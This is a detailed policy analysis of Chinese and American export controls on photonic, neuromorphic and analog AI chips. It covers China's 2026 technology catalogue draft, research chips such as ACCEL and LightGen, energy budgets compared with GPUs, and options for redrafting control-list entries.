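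China's dual-use system rests on the Export Control Law and a single control list, which the government introduced in December 2024. An annual licensing catalogue implements the system. According to 商务部、海关总署's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), the notice from the commerce ministry and customs, the current catalogue took effect on 1 January 2026 and draws on both the control list and the customs tariff. A Chinese exporter of a learning chip has to search the control list itself, because an item's presence on the Wassenaar list does not establish whether China controls it.

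If a chip is on China's dual-use control list, whether it can be exported can depend on the buyer's country. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), a review by the law firm Han Kun, describes an order of 6 January 2026 that bans all dual-use exports to Japanese military users. The ban extends to any other buyer or use that would add to Japan's military strength. China had tightened its rules on dual-use exports to the United States in 2024.

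### The draft of October 2026

China's second system is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. It covers know-how, such as designs, patents and source code, and has existed since 2001. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions.

China's proposed revision of its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export covers 40 items. Of these, 23 fall under AI, in four areas: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (新华网, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power. A commerce ministry spokesperson says 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted (新华网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

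Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention brain-inspired, in-memory or photonic chips.

The technical limits of China's controls are in an annex, and the published accounts of it don't mention neuromorphic or optical chips. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the code 266506X for the design of AI chips at 14 nanometers or below and for advanced packaging. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports restrictions on design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which place several dies side by side on a shared base or stack them. 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine Nanfengchuang, distinguishes the design of processors, flash memory and working memory, and lists floating-point capability and the use of bonding among the criteria.

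A summary can omit an entry, so a Chinese designer should search the annex itself for 类脑 (brain-inspired), 存算一体 (in-memory computing) and 光计算 (optical computing). Even if none of these terms appears, the general wording could still cover such chips.

### Three Chinese designs

A spiking chip made at 28 nanometers that uses only integer arithmetic and ordinary packaging meets none of the reported criteria, even if it can learn. The same chip made at 12 nanometers would meet one. It is unclear from the accounts whether meeting one criterion is enough for a processor design to be controlled. If it is, the move to 12 nanometers would subject the chip's layout to export controls. Under American law, the move would not affect whether the chip is a neural computer.

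For a photonic processor, the important criterion is probably packaging. Shanghai-based Lightelligence combines a photonic chip and an electronic chip in one package. The waveguides are far coarser than 14 nanometers, but the technique for joining the two chips could count as advanced packaging or bonding. If so, China would restrict the know-how for a machine like PACE because of how its makers assemble it, regardless of how it computes with light.

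An in-memory chip could come under more than one heading because it is both a processor and a memory. A design that computes inside stacked flash cells should be checked against the flash entry as well as the AI chip entry.

Photonic interconnects could also be controlled, although they do no computing. Token Runner lists a separate entry, 266507X, for the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, and 荣智慧 reports that the entry includes conditions on high-speed links between the cards. Know-how for an optical link could therefore need a license if it is meant for a cluster of that size.

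### Know-how in, products out

The spokesperson says the catalogue does not cover products made with the listed technologies. Under the draft, a Chinese company could sell its finished chips abroad but would still need permission to sell the drawings, whereas the American list controls both.

It also excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry plans automatic licenses for sending a design to a foreign factory, joint research using foreign resources, and new open-source releases. It says these licenses would let exports proceed almost as soon as a company reports them.

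A Chinese startup could therefore get quick permission from Beijing to send a 12-nanometer layout to a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry, which is equipped largely with American machines, might still refuse the order because of the American presumption about advanced chips.

The United States and China also treat remote use differently. The American rule of November 2026 restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet without receiving any controlled technology.

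### Registration already applies

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, but companies must already register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the annex, including under unfinished deals. This requirement took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the final catalogue replaces it.

Companies have to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license a foreign party to use it, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of the business that holds it. Registration is not a license, but companies must state on the form who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth.

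That last case matters for startups. 荣智慧 connects the draft with Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again.

A neuromorphic startup in Hangzhou with a 12-nanometer design could face the same problem if an American company offered to buy it. If the design is in the annex, the change of owner alone requires registration now, and would probably require a license once the catalogue is final, even if no chip or drawing crosses a border.

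## Whether these machines can replace AI accelerators

AI accelerators train large models and run the finished models for users. No optical or neuromorphic machine is known to have trained a large language model, and the few that run language models use small ones or ones of undisclosed size. On narrower tasks, several research chips beat GPUs by factors of hundreds or even millions. These factors depend on the task, how well it suits the GPU, and which parts of the machine the researchers include in the measurement.

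### Sorting images with ACCEL and Taichi

Much of the policy interest in optical computing goes back to ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti et al., 2023) reports tests of the chip on photographs of horses, ambulances and wardrobes. Patterned glass plates bend the light from each picture onto a grid of 32 × 32 detectors. Stored weights send each detector's current to a positive or a negative wire, and the difference between the wires is the score for one category. A comparator picks the highest score, so the chip needs no analog-to-digital converter.

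ACCEL classified 82 percent of the images correctly, using 72 nanoseconds and 4.38 nanojoules per image. An Nvidia A100 running a digital network of the same accuracy took 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules. ACCEL was about 3,600 times as fast and 4 million times as energy-efficient. Its energy figure includes the laser, memory and control circuits as well as the analog computing.

However, the GPU was using only about 0.03 percent of its capacity. Chen and colleagues estimate that LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, needs 21.7 million operations to match ACCEL's accuracy. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full capacity it would finish in 0.07 microseconds. GPUs are most efficient when they process many images together, but this test supplied one at a time. That is a fair test for a sensor that must react to every frame immediately, but the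 factor of 4 million doesn't apply to a data center.

Chen and colleagues also report an efficiency of 74,800 trillion operations per joule when they count every operation the light performs as it crosses the plates, and 4,950 trillion when they count only the operations LeNet would need. An H100 at full load performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, according to Nvidia's ratings.

The uses that Chen and colleagues propose are civilian, including wearable devices, self-driving cars and industrial inspection.

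A Tsinghua team with some of the same members then tried harder tasks on Taichi, a set of linked photonic chips. In *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aimed to overcome the errors that had limited photonic circuits to simple tasks and shallow models. Taichi can distinguish more than a thousand kinds of handwritten character. The reported efficiency of its photonic chiplets is 160 trillion operations per joule, less than 1/400 of ACCEL's.

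### Generating images with LightGen

Yitong Chen, first author on the ACCEL paper, later led a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that built LightGen. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip creates images. A patterned surface compresses a picture into the light in a bundle of optical fibers, and a second optical stage turns that light into a new picture.

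Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026) reports that LightGen has more than 2 million photonic neurons and produces animal pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. It performs 35,700 trillion operations per second and 664 trillion per joule, both more than 100 times the figures for an A100. The team measured LightGen's speed and energy efficiency end to end. Dividing the speed by the efficiency gives a power of about 54 watts, so the energy figure must include much more than passive optics.

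The device that imprints the picture on the light limits LightGen's speed. With a faster one, the chip could in theory run about 160,000 times as fast.

LightGen matched well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, only on specific tasks, with subjects such as animals and furniture. Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything a user describes. *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as LightGen, explains why this gap is hard to close. An all-optical chip is fast, but powerful nonlinear operations and programmability are difficult to achieve with light alone. Adding electronics provides both, but makes the chip slower and increases its power use.

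### Spiking computers and spiking language models

Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer with 960 chips, has the most neurons of the Chinese systems. According to Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), it has over 2 billion spiking neurons, can learn while it runs, and typically uses 2,000 watts, about as much as three H100s. Its ability to learn would make it a neural computer even under the narrow reading of 4A004.b.

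The university says Darwin Monkey runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that can reason and solve mathematical problems, but it gives no model size, speed or comparison with a GPU. Each chip supports just over 100 million synapses, or about 96 billion across the whole machine, while the full DeepSeek-R1 model has 671 billion weights. If each weight needs its own synapse, Darwin Monkey must be running a much smaller version.

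Another Chinese group, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), adapted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open language model, to spikes in *SpikingBrain*, producing versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The smaller one starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as a standard model. But this gain comes from a method of handling long texts that needs less computation, and both models run on GPUs. The team trained them on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer.

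*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 5 billion weights, trained in under 7,000 hours of A100 time. The model converts its internal numbers into trains of spikes, 64 percent of which are empty, so a suitable chip could skip that work. In simulation, such a chip needed 46.5 percent less power and 70.6 percent less area than a comparable 8-bit design at the same clock speed. The accuracy loss was only 0.69 percent. This is promising for neuromorphic hardware, but nobody has yet shown these savings on a working chip, and the training still depended on GPUs.

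### Solving equations on an analog chip

In October 2025, a claim spread that a chip from Peking University could be 1,000 times as fast as an H100. The chip solves matrix equations, which are common in wireless communications and scientific computing. Solving these equations is a different operation from the matrix multiplication that takes up most of a language model's time.

To illustrate the method with a single number, suppose the chip has to solve 4x = 3. It should multiply 3 by 0.25 to get 0.75, but its imprecise analog circuit multiplies by 0.2 instead.

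1. The circuit's first answer is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.
2. A more precise multiplication gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is 0.6 short of 3.
3. The circuit converts the shortfall into a correction, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the answer becomes 0.72.
4. Another round gives 0.744.

Each round removes four fifths of the error. Zuo, Wang and colleagues did the same with matrices of up to 16 × 16 in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025). They gained about 3 bits of precision per round and reached 24 bits after about ten rounds.

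They compare their analog solver with a single core of an H100, a GPU that has 16,896 cores. For a 128 × 128 matrix, they project about 10 times one core's speed and 3 to 5 times its energy efficiency. The 1,000-fold speedup assumes larger arrays and faster amplifiers than they have built. Even then, one solver would run at about a seventeenth of the whole GPU's speed. A manufacturer could put many solvers on a chip, but converters take up most of each solver's area.

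Peking University said the higher speed would come "with future improvements". But it compared the device with "top digital processors" such as the H100, and readers could easily take this as a comparison with the whole GPU.

### An energy budget for an optical core

In most hybrid machines, the optical part uses little energy compared with the electronics around it. For example, a core that multiplies 32 inputs by a 32 × 32 grid of weights 10 billion times a second performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates in each 0.1-nanosecond pass. The component figures below come from *Green Light* (2026), a study of photonic accelerators for small devices, except those for the laser and off-chip memory, which are assumed round numbers.

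- **Optical core:** a 500-milliwatt laser and 32 detectors use 54 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per pass.
- **Converters and amplifiers:** each of the 32 inputs needs a 50-milliwatt digital-to-analog converter. Each of the 32 outputs needs a 30-milliwatt analog-to-digital converter and a 3-milliwatt amplifier. Together they add 266 picojoules.
- **On-chip memory and data links:** these add 22 picojoules.
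- **Off-chip memory:** loading 1,024 new 4-bit weights at 4 picojoules per bit takes 16,384 picojoules. If the core uses the weights for 100 passes before replacing them, this adds 164 picojoules to each.

An H100 at full load needs about 724 picojoules for the same number of operations. The last three rows of the table add the same energy for loading weights to both machines' totals.

| What the budget includes | Optical machine (picojoules) | H100 (picojoules) | Optical advantage |
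|---|---|---|---|
| Optical core only | 54 | 724 | 13.5 times |
| Plus converters and amplifiers | 319 | 724 | 2.3 times |
| Plus on-chip memory and links | 341 | 724 | 2.1 times |
| Plus weights, each set used 100 times | 505 | 888 | 1.8 times |
| Plus weights, each set used 10 times | 1,980 | 2,363 | 1.2 times |
| Plus weights, each set used once | 16,725 | 17,108 | 1.02 times |

Even this budget favors the optical machine, because its inputs are 4-bit while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at roughly 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The optical machine reaches only 6 trillion, even without counting the energy needed to load its weights.

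Raising the precision takes much more power. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a converter's power doubles with each extra bit. Going from 4 to 8 bits would multiply the power of the input converters by 16, and each pass would then take about 2,740 picojoules, nearly four times the H100's figure. Zhu and colleagues call this the "precision wall".

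Analog designers can't avoid the precision limit simply by accepting noise. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that analog computers can in theory compute anything that digital ones can, but that a task needing more memory on a digital machine needs more precision on an analog one. Splitting numbers into short slices raises precision but takes more steps. Zuo and colleagues needed 288 low-precision multiplications to solve one 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers.

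A larger core does more arithmetic per conversion. A 128 × 128 core has four times as many converters as a 32 × 32 core but does 16 times as much arithmetic. Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence therefore expect efficiency to improve rapidly with scale. But light weakens as it passes through more components, so a larger core needs a stronger laser.

Careful design may also reduce the energy used for conversion. Zhu and colleagues simulated whole systems at 8 bits, including converters and memory, and one crossbar design used less energy per operation than a B200. The review's lead author helped develop that design. The result shows that the energy overhead of conversion may be avoidable, but because it comes from a simulation, it doesn't show that any built machine has avoided it.

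Lightmatter has built a processor whose speed and power work out to about 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion at that precision. However, *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) argues that photonic systems can still achieve higher throughput, despite their extra interface overhead, because they perform so many operations at once.

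### Weights that don't fit

A language model with 7 billion weights uses nearly all of them to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. A 128 × 128 optical core holds 16,384 weights, so it would have to load new ones about 427,000 times per token. With 8-bit weights, those loads total 7 gigabytes. The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second, so a machine with the same memory would need at least 2.1 milliseconds per token even if the optical arithmetic took no time.

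An optical core saves more energy when it serves many users together, because it can use each set of weights for all of them before loading the next. For this reason, an analysis described in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* found that optical language models save energy mainly when the models and batches are large. Low-power devices that serve one user benefit least, unless their model is small enough to stay on the chip.

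The attention step in a language model is harder still. It compares the tokens in a text with each other, so both matrices being multiplied change constantly. A mesh of interferometers needs each new matrix converted into settings for its phase shifters. For a 12 × 12 matrix, Zhu and colleagues put this calculation at about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, far longer than the multiplication itself. They conclude that such meshes are unsuitable for attention.

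Other designs avoid this calculation by using fast modulators for both sets of numbers. Designers can also place a small capacitor beside each optical weight to hold its voltage, so one converter can set many weights in turn. This reduces the weight converters in a 128 × 128 core from 16,384 to 128. In designs that represent numbers by brightness, handling negative values can take two to four times as much hardware and energy.

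### Nonlinear steps, training and software

Hybrid machines usually leave nonlinear functions to electronics. A typical model with 7 billion weights has about 32 layers, each with several multiplications, so a hybrid machine running it would convert between light and electricity more than 100 times per token. ACCEL avoids most of these conversions because its network is shallow and its detectors provide the one nonlinear step it needs.

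Training is more demanding than running a finished model because the machine has to store intermediate results, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and rewrite the weights many times. Some of the materials that hold optical weights without power wear out after repeated rewriting.

Most teams therefore train on digital computers and copy the weights to the photonic chip. Manufacturing variations and heat can then make the chip much less accurate than the digital model, according to *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence*. ACCEL's all-analog version recognized 98 percent of handwritten digits in simulation but 90.9 percent in an experiment, mainly because the experiment used larger pixels. Adding a small digital layer raised the experimental figure to 97.1 percent.

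One remedy is to run the network forward on the optical hardware and calculate the corrections digitally. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks*, moved most of the training onto the optical system. These methods make training more accurate, but nobody has used them for a model close to the size of a modern language model.

Software is another obstacle. Nvidia's customers can use programming tools that developers have improved for nearly two decades, while a company selling photonic computers has to write its own compiler and persuade customers to adapt their models.

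### Chips from older factories

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep China from making advanced logic chips, broadly those at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. The controls restrict the most advanced manufacturing equipment, and China can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines at all. Photonic and analog chips matter to this policy because many of them can be made without such equipment.

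SMIC, China's largest foundry, made ACCEL's electronics on a decades-old 180-nanometer process. The Peking University chip used a 40-nanometer process. *Controlling Light*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Lightelligence's chief executive as saying that photonics could let 28-nanometer electronics achieve the effect of 7-nanometer chips.

The optical part of a hybrid computer can be made with an old manufacturing process, but a fast hybrid also needs good electronics and memory. CSIS notes that Lightmatter reportedly paired 90-nanometer photonics with 12-nanometer electronics, and 12 nanometers is within the range that the controls are meant to restrict. A Chinese machine for large language models would also need a lot of fast memory, and the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Photonics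 could therefore reduce China's dependence on advanced logic factories without removing the other bottlenecks.

China is nevertheless building production capacity. In June 2025, CHIPX, a photonics center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, completed a production line for chips made of thin-film lithium niobate, a material that can modulate light rapidly. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, a comment from a German institute that studies China, puts the line's capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. The line can make more than similar European ones, but it is still a research line. The largest commercial silicon factories process more than 12,000 wafers a week, and those wafers are twice as wide.

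### Replacement or complement

In June 2026, Shanghai opened a photonic computing laboratory at the same university. According to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026), the university runs it jointly with Lightelligence, and officials have coordinated funding from several science programs.

CSIS expects photonics to complement electronics and considers optical computing "possibly years, if not decades away". It wrote this before LightGen and before Lightmatter published its working processor, so "decades" now looks too cautious for specialized machines. But CSIS's main reason still applies, which is that photonic processors do a narrow range of tasks while GPUs can do almost any.

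Zou Weiwen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, is more hopeful. In Jiang's report *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, Zou calls optical computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power". But Zou acknowledges fundamental scientific challenges and, according to The Next Web, a lack of mature software and algorithms. Zou and CSIS therefore disagree mostly about how much to expect and how soon. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University whom CSIS quotes, goes further, predicting that photonic chips will eventually make electronic ones obsolete.

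Recent products and research fit the CSIS view better than Yao's. Lightmatter's latest products are mostly interconnects. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that also uses light to link standard electronic chips, which still do the computing.

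## Where the controls should draw the line

Governments could keep controlling neuromorphic and optical hardware by architecture, as 4A004 does. They could add a performance floor to that entry or delete it. Other options include applying one performance measure to every kind of chip, restricting the materials and tools used to make the chips, and restricting what buyers do with the finished machines.

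Three imaginary products make the options easier to compare:

- The **learning chip** goes into a hearing aid or a small drone. It uses 5 milliwatts, performs 10 billion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second and changes its own connections. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.16.
- The **optical accelerator** is a data center processor with a TPP of 20,000, about a quarter more than an Nvidia H100. Reaching that score would take roughly 76 optical cores of 128 × 128, running at 1 GHz with 8-bit numbers. Lightmatter's processor has four cores of that size. Electronics take over between layers.
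- The **interconnect** joins thousands of GPUs by light. It does no arithmetic, so its TPP is zero.

Only the learning chip currently falls clearly under one of the stricter entries, 4A004.b. The optical accelerator is probably not an "optical computer", because it converts light into electricity after every multiplication. One could also argue that the AI accelerator thresholds in 3A090 don't apply to the optical accelerator, because that entry uses the word "digital". The interconnect may fall under 4A003.g, depending on the exclusions.

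### The search for emerging technologies

In 2018 Congress authorized the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials have to consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began that November with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which requested comments on 14 areas. These included AI chipsets, memory-centric logic and neural networks, but not neuromorphic or optical computing by name. BIS also said it did not seek to alter controls on technology already on the list. The process was a way to add entries, so it gave officials no occasion to reconsider old ones such as 4A004.

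*Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) describes the more than 200 responses. A coalition representing all major American research universities warned that vague controls would stifle science, and asked BIS to target particular countries instead of the whole world. The Optical Society pointed out that optics or photonics plays a part in nearly all 14 areas. The National Venture Capital Association said that licenses for foreign employees would heavily burden startups.

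The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chipmakers, made the longest case. It argued that existing rules already cover the know-how for developing military items, so any remaining gap must be very small. Some of its members reported that multinational customers were starting to "design out" American chips, partly because they feared new controls. The industry spends about 18 percent of its revenue on research, so at that rate a company that loses $100 million in sales would cut its research budget by about $18 million.

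The association's members sell chips, so its forecasts of harm should be discounted somewhat. Its test for foreign availability is easier to check. It wanted the United States to act alone only on technologies that no other country has, and suggested asking companies which foreign rivals could replace them. All three products would have trouble passing that test. Dresden and Zhejiang have chips that learn, Q.ANT and Lightelligence make optical processors, and the Chinese company Zhongji Innolight leads the world in optical modules. But a rival in the same field may not have an equally good product, and nobody sells an optical accelerator with a TPP of 20,000.

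The process moved slowly. In August 2020, BIS asked for comments on "foundational" technologies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) again wanted narrow controls shared by other countries, and SEMI, which represents chip equipment makers, urged caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then sought comments on brain-computer interfaces, which had drawn about 13 comments in the first round. Controls on quantum computers followed in September 2024, almost six years after the first request.

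### Keeping control by architecture

The House Select Committee on China (2024) has come closest to endorsing control by architecture. In October 2024 its two leaders, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the Commerce Secretary to consider naming silicon photonics equipment and products on the control list. (Silicon photonics means making optical parts on silicon with ordinary chip manufacturing methods.) They also wanted BIS to consider investigating leading Chinese photonics companies.

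Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi feared that photonics could make the October 2022 controls on AI chips irrelevant. They cited experts who expect a 1,000-fold gain in speed. The measured results support that figure only for narrow tasks. They also pointed to interest from Huawei and the Nanjing Electronic Devices Institute, both on the Entity List.

The existing list mentions photonics in more places than they suggested. 4A004.c has named optical computers since at least 2001, and 3A001.a.6 covers some optical chips with internal lasers. They wrote that the list might not mention photonics at all, apart from some equipment under 6A005, an entry for lasers. They had better grounds for saying that hybrid chips, which combine optics and electronics, probably fall outside the existing entries.

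The best argument for an architecture test is that officials can adopt it before they know what level of performance is dangerous. To set a performance threshold, they need to know that level, and for a technology with few products they can only guess. If they wait for evidence, the know-how may already have spread. A maker also can't escape an architecture test by lowering a chip's clock speed.

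SPIE (2019), a society for optics and photonics that represents 650 companies and about 19,000 scientists, gave the best reply. It argued that companies are unlikely to invest in a field if they expect to need a license for every product, and that university researchers then lose the partners who would turn their work into something useful. SPIE wanted BIS to wait until a technology was mature enough to assess, then set thresholds at the level where BIS identifies a specific military use or security risk.

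Designers can also get around an architecture test. The learning chip's maker could move the learning to a companion processor and sell the two separately. The maker of a true optical computer could put a detector and a new modulator between two layers. Both changes make the product somewhat slower and less energy-efficient, but it might no longer meet the definition.

The committee's approach would reverse the current results. Depending on its wording, an entry for silicon photonics would cover the optical accelerator and the interconnect but not the learning chip, which is electronic. It would also cover ordinary optical modules for telephone and internet networks. American sellers of those modules would then need export licenses to compete with Innolight, which wouldn't need a U.S. license for products made without American technology.

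### A performance floor, or no entry at all

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) already removed one architecture entry, 3A001.a.9, which covered neural network chips. The stated reason was that 3A090 now covered chips for machine learning. BIS accepted that neural network chips too slow for 3A090 would become easier to export. The stated reason applies only in the United States, because 3A090 is not on the common Wassenaar list.

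The same reasoning would support deleting 4A004. The learning chip would drop to a lightly controlled entry or to EAR99. A fast neural computer could fall under 4A090 instead. In the eCFR text, 4A090 covers digital, analog and hybrid computers, but only if they contain a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, so the optical accelerator would be no easier to classify than it is now.

None of the large industry commenters asked BIS to delete 4A004 by name, but several took positions that lend some support to deleting it. SPIE wanted performance parameters, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to review and update the whole list regularly. According to Schwarber, IBM objected to controls on technologies that have long been widely used around the world.

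A defender of 4A004 could reasonably reply that computing power is a poor guide to danger in a small device. A drone that learns to recognize a new target without a radio link might be valuable to an army even with a TPP of 0.16. But an ordinary low-power processor can also run learning software, and most buyers can get one without a license, so 4A004 mainly denies them longer battery life.

A performance floor would be a compromise, and the lower tier's threshold of 8 trillion operations per second is an obvious candidate. The learning chip performs 0.02 trillion, so the floor would exempt it. Intel's Loihi 2 is harder to classify because one of Intel's performance figures puts it above that floor and the other puts it far below. BIS would have to decide how to count spikes before a floor would be useful to exporters.

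### The quantum computer entry as a model

Entry 4A906 shows how officials can write a graded control for an immature technology. It combines the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with the error rate of the C-NOT gate, an operation in which one qubit controls whether another flips.

| Working, connected qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 percent or less |
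| 100 to 199 | 0.1 percent or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 percent or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 percent or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 percent or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 percent or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 percent or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.2 percent is outside the entry. It becomes controlled if its maker either halves the error rate or adds 50 qubits while keeping the error rate the same.

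Qubit count and error rate should be considered together because extra qubits are of little use if errors accumulate and the calculation fails before it ends. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per gate, a sequence of 1,000 gates runs without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent at an error rate of 0.01 percent.

The entry's lowest step can control a small, very accurate machine before the machine does anything that a conventional computer can't. An ordinary computer can simulate 34 qubits exactly by storing 2<sup>34</sup> numbers, which takes about 275 gigabytes and fits in one large server. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed.

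Several features of 4A906 would transfer well to controls on optical and neural computers. The entry defines "working" and "connected" qubits and explicitly excludes annealers, a different type of quantum computer. Under one of its notes, a photonic machine can qualify even though it creates its qubits only while it runs. 4A004 has no comparable guidance on what counts as a logic element or a changed connection. 4A906 also covers links between qubit chips if they are specially designed for a controlled machine, so a maker can't easily avoid the control by selling a computer in pieces.

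An optical version could combine TPP with the measured error of a matrix multiplication, which would avoid having to assign a bit length to light. But users can trade speed for accuracy after they buy a machine, as Gong and colleagues did by cutting numbers into short slices. 4A906 deals with a similar problem by counting physical qubits and physical errors, before any error correction. An optical entry would likewise have to be based on tests of the raw hardware with a standard set of matrices, at a fixed temperature and after a fixed calibration.

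For neural computers, the natural measures to use are the number of connections that can learn and how fast they change. A threshold of 1 billion connections would exempt each individual chip in China's Darwin Monkey, which has just over 100 million, but control the whole machine, which has more than 100 billion. However, connection counts are hard to compare across chips, because a connection in BrainChip's Akida may hold one bit while one in another chip holds eight. It is also unclear why 1 billion connections would be more dangerous than 900 million.

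The comparison with quantum computers is weak because neuromorphic and optical machines mostly do the same work as a GPU, with different speed and energy use, whereas a large, accurate quantum computer could solve some problems that no conventional machine can. If neuromorphic and optical machines had their own scale, an optical machine could need a license while a faster GPU did not. Measuring errors would be more useful as a correction inside a common measure than as the basis of a separate entry.

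The quantum rule is also more lenient toward researchers. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees from American universities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that requiring licenses for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress. It instead issued a general license that requires annual reports on who has access. The American Institute of Physics notes that the bureau reserved the right to add license requirements later.

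A Chinese doctoral student in the United States can therefore see controlled quantum computer designs under that general license, but needs an individual license to see confidential designs for a neural computer. The universities' objections influenced the new entry for quantum computers but not the old one for neural computers.

### One measure for every machine

The main supporter of a common measure is BIS, which adopted TPP in 2023 to replace several separate tests. BIS could bring the optical accelerator clearly into 3A090 by deleting the word "digital" and adding a rule for the bit length of analog signals. A common measure is appealing because it is fair, since two machines that do the same work would face the same rule whether they use electrons or light.

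In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group supports measuring performance but objects to fixed thresholds because they go out of date quickly. In October 2022, BIS set the threshold for advanced logic at 16 and 14 nanometers, when leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. Triolo describes a threshold that moves with the technology. If the limit were one tenth of the best chip's TPP, for example, the optical accelerator would remain controlled until the best chip's TPP passed 200,000.

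Kashif and colleagues argue that thresholds based on operation counts don't suit chips that compute only when a spike arrives, because such chips can do useful work with very few operations. Officials could count at least four things, and each would produce a different ranking.

TPP counts **peak operations**, which a maker can calculate from the design and an official can check against a datasheet. To stay below the limit, the maker of the optical accelerator could divide it into 13 chips with a TPP of 1,538 each. The buyer would then need fast links to make the chips work as one machine, which the interconnect could provide. Interconnects have a TPP of zero, so a TPP limit misses the product that makes this workaround practical.

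Controls could be based on how much useful work a machine does on a benchmark. NeuroBench, a project by universities and companies, measures the accuracy, delay and energy use of neuromorphic and conventional machines on the same tasks, such as recognizing gestures from a camera that registers only changes. This comes closer to what a buyer cares about, but it gives makers an incentive to score badly. A company could submit a chip with a slow compiler, get it classified as uncontrolled, and send customers a better compiler a month later.

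Small choices can also change the result of a benchmark comparison. When IBM compared NorthPole with GPUs on a language model, NorthPole used 4-bit numbers for the signals passing between layers, while the GPUs used 16-bit. A chip's maker could choose settings that make it look slow as easily as settings that make it look fast.

**Energy per operation.** The learning chip performs 4 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 2.8 trillion for an H100. A control on efficiency would therefore cover a 5-milliwatt chip before the GPUs that train large models. Efficiency matters in a drone or satellite, but a large data center can compensate for poor efficiency by buying more electricity. A manufacturer could also evade the control by shipping a chip with its voltage set too high, so that it wastes power in the official test, and letting the buyer lower the voltage.

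Chips running language models often wait for data, so memory bandwidth can matter more than computing speed. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, peak computing speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while memory bandwidth rose only about fourfold. Some designers accept modest computing speed in exchange for much faster access to memory, and TPP underrates their chips.

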